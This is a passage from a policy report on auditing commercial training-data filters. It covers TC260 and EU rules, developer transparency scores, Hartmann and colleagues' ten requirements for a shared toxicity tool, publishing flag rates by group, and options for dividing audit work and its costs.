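The 5% rule can remove a lot of permitted text. If 60 of 1,000 posts on a forum fall into a banned category, a company that follows the rule must also discard the other 940. The TC260 document holds the company that offers the AI service responsible, even if that company hires an outside cleaner. The document also pushes developers to leave out the same political material even if they use different cleaners, which leaves users with no domestic alternative. Its categories and thresholds are at least public, unlike those of many commercial filters.

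Governments elsewhere influence filtering too, usually for narrower purposes. On December 2, 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if their makers intend this or fail to take adequate precautions. The law's explanatory text lists data cleaning among the possible precautions. The case for this ban is strong, but a filter aimed at sexual material can also remove medical pages, as C4's blocklist did.

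A regulator could more safely require measurements without dictating which opinions stay in the data. It could choose the auditor, protect the evidence and require the auditor to publish the results. Politics could still influence what developers fixed, for example if a government required tests for bias against its own supporters but not against a minority.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

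Few developers publish enough to replace an audit. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may be due to changes in which companies were scored and what they were asked. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

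Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of technical reports found a similar decline. Even a high score would show only that a company is open about its filter, not that the filter is fair, since a company could earn it by describing a badly biased filter in detail.

### Ten requirements for a shared tool

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective, five technical and five about governance. They wrote them for a public research tool, so a commercial cleaner inside a customer's cloud is a demanding test:

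| Requirement | What it involves | How a cleaner in a customer's cloud could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Numbered versions, and a record of the version behind each result | Feasible, if customers also save their settings |
| Validity | A stated meaning for each score, and its limits | Feasible for the service |
| Context | Information on who is speaking, to whom, and what came before | Rarely possible for crawled pages |
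| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how much people disagree | Feasible, but needs many human ratings |
| Languages | Separate results for each supported language | Feasible with public test pages |
| Independence | Open-source software, independent of any vendor and of the models it evaluates | Conflicts with selling private software, though others can evaluate the models |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and rating instructions open to outside audit | Possible under a confidentiality agreement |
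| Legitimacy | Definitions written with affected communities, with disagreements recorded | Possible for defaults, but customers can change them |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with findings and repairs published | Needs customers' cooperation |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder | Depends on sales, unless another body can take over |

The easiest improvements are numbered versions and a clear statement of what each score means. Even these are uncommon, and Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available toxicity classifier provides both. Contributors to EleutherAI's free software for testing language models do use version numbers, giving a task a new one whenever a change would make old and new results incomparable.

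Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Taken literally, it would rule out a company like DatologyAI, whose business depends on software that competitors can't copy. A weaker version would let the cleaning company keep its code but bar it from grading the models trained on its data. This would prevent the circular testing that made Perspective's mistakes hard to see, but it wouldn't let customers repair the filter if the company closed.

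A data-cleaning service could deposit old versions of its filters with a neutral organisation. Hartmann and colleagues cite Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. They want three academic associations to set up a permanent body, which could similarly take in and keep retired tools. Commercial filters would need stricter terms, such as releasing the code only if the company shuts down.

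Two problems remain unsolved. Giving a filter more context means storing more personal information about writers and the people they write about. Tools also need regular maintenance as language changes, while research grants end after a few years. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't estimate the cost, and they haven't tested their requirements on a working system. Their requirements are therefore useful as questions to ask a data-cleaning service, but there is no evidence yet that a service could meet them at a reasonable cost.

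### Publishing how often filters flag each group

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* proposes that anyone who releases a filter's word list should also publish how often the filter flags text about different groups. It also recommends asking members of those groups how training data represents them, then testing the filters on the material they identify.

A commercial data-cleaning service could do much of this without seeing a customer's documents or revealing its classifier. It could run each new version of the classifier on a fixed sample of Common Crawl and publish the share of text it flags for each group. The sample would need to include text that no filter flags, which the audit's percentages left out.

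Results on public pages might not hold for a customer's private collection or for settings the customer has changed. The cleaning company could therefore include a sealed set of test pages with its software. The customer would run the software on these pages locally and send an auditor only the counts, software version and thresholds. DatologyAI advertises that nothing leaves the customer's environment, so its customers would have to agree to this small exception. Customers might also use gentler settings for the test than for real work, unless the software logged the settings for both.

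Published flagging rates can encourage the wrong fix. If a filter flags more sentences about women because it removes pornography, the easiest way to improve the figure is to keep more pornography. Each rate should therefore come with human reviewers' estimate of how much of the flagged text was worth keeping. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* warns that people could misuse findings of bias to argue against efforts to stop hate speech, which is another reason to publish what the filter removed correctly.

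The audit's researchers acknowledge that their two annotators were too few to show how judgements vary between cultures. A data-cleaning service that consulted two people from a group of millions would have the same weakness.

### Ways to divide the work

Because no candidate can do the whole audit well, a practical arrangement would combine several of them:

| Arrangement | Division of labour | Main cost | Main weakness |
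|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing with local checks | The service publishes results for each version, and customers test their own settings | Staff time at every customer | Nobody independent checks the results |
| A shared auditor | Customers jointly hire an auditor, who compares their settings in confidence | Fees and legal agreements | Customers may refuse to cooperate with rivals or reveal their supplier |
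| A public test bank | A non-profit maintains the test pages and pays community reviewers, while customers run the tests | Reviewers' pay and constant updating | The non-profit can't force anyone to take part |
| An auditor chosen by a regulator | The regulator appoints the auditor, and the service pays | New law, inspectors and compliance work | Slow, and open to political pressure |

Self-testing could start soonest and would probably catch simple faults, such as a word list that removes sex-education pages. It suits customers with a good data team, but gives little protection to those who accept every preset and have nobody to run the checks.

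A shared auditor could spread the cost of more expensive tests. The comparison of filtered and unfiltered models described earlier would cost about $210,000, or $10,500 each if twenty customers split it. If DatologyAI's annual revenue is close to $30 million, it could pay for the test alone with less than 1% of that. Cost is therefore a weak reason for never running such a test on small models, though repeating it for every version, dialect and customer setting would cost far more.

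The public test bank would give affected communities the most influence, because they would help write the questions as well as judge the answers. Its organisers would have to keep some pages secret and find steady funding from several sources. A test bank that depended on one large cleaner for money would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by that cleaner.

An auditor chosen by a regulator has the best chance of getting access to a company that refuses to cooperate. This kind of audit would make most sense for services with many customers, or where a model trained on the cleaned data helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. For a service with two small customers, the audit paperwork could cost more than the cleaning. That expense could also drive small cleaners out of business and leave developers more dependent on the largest cleaner.
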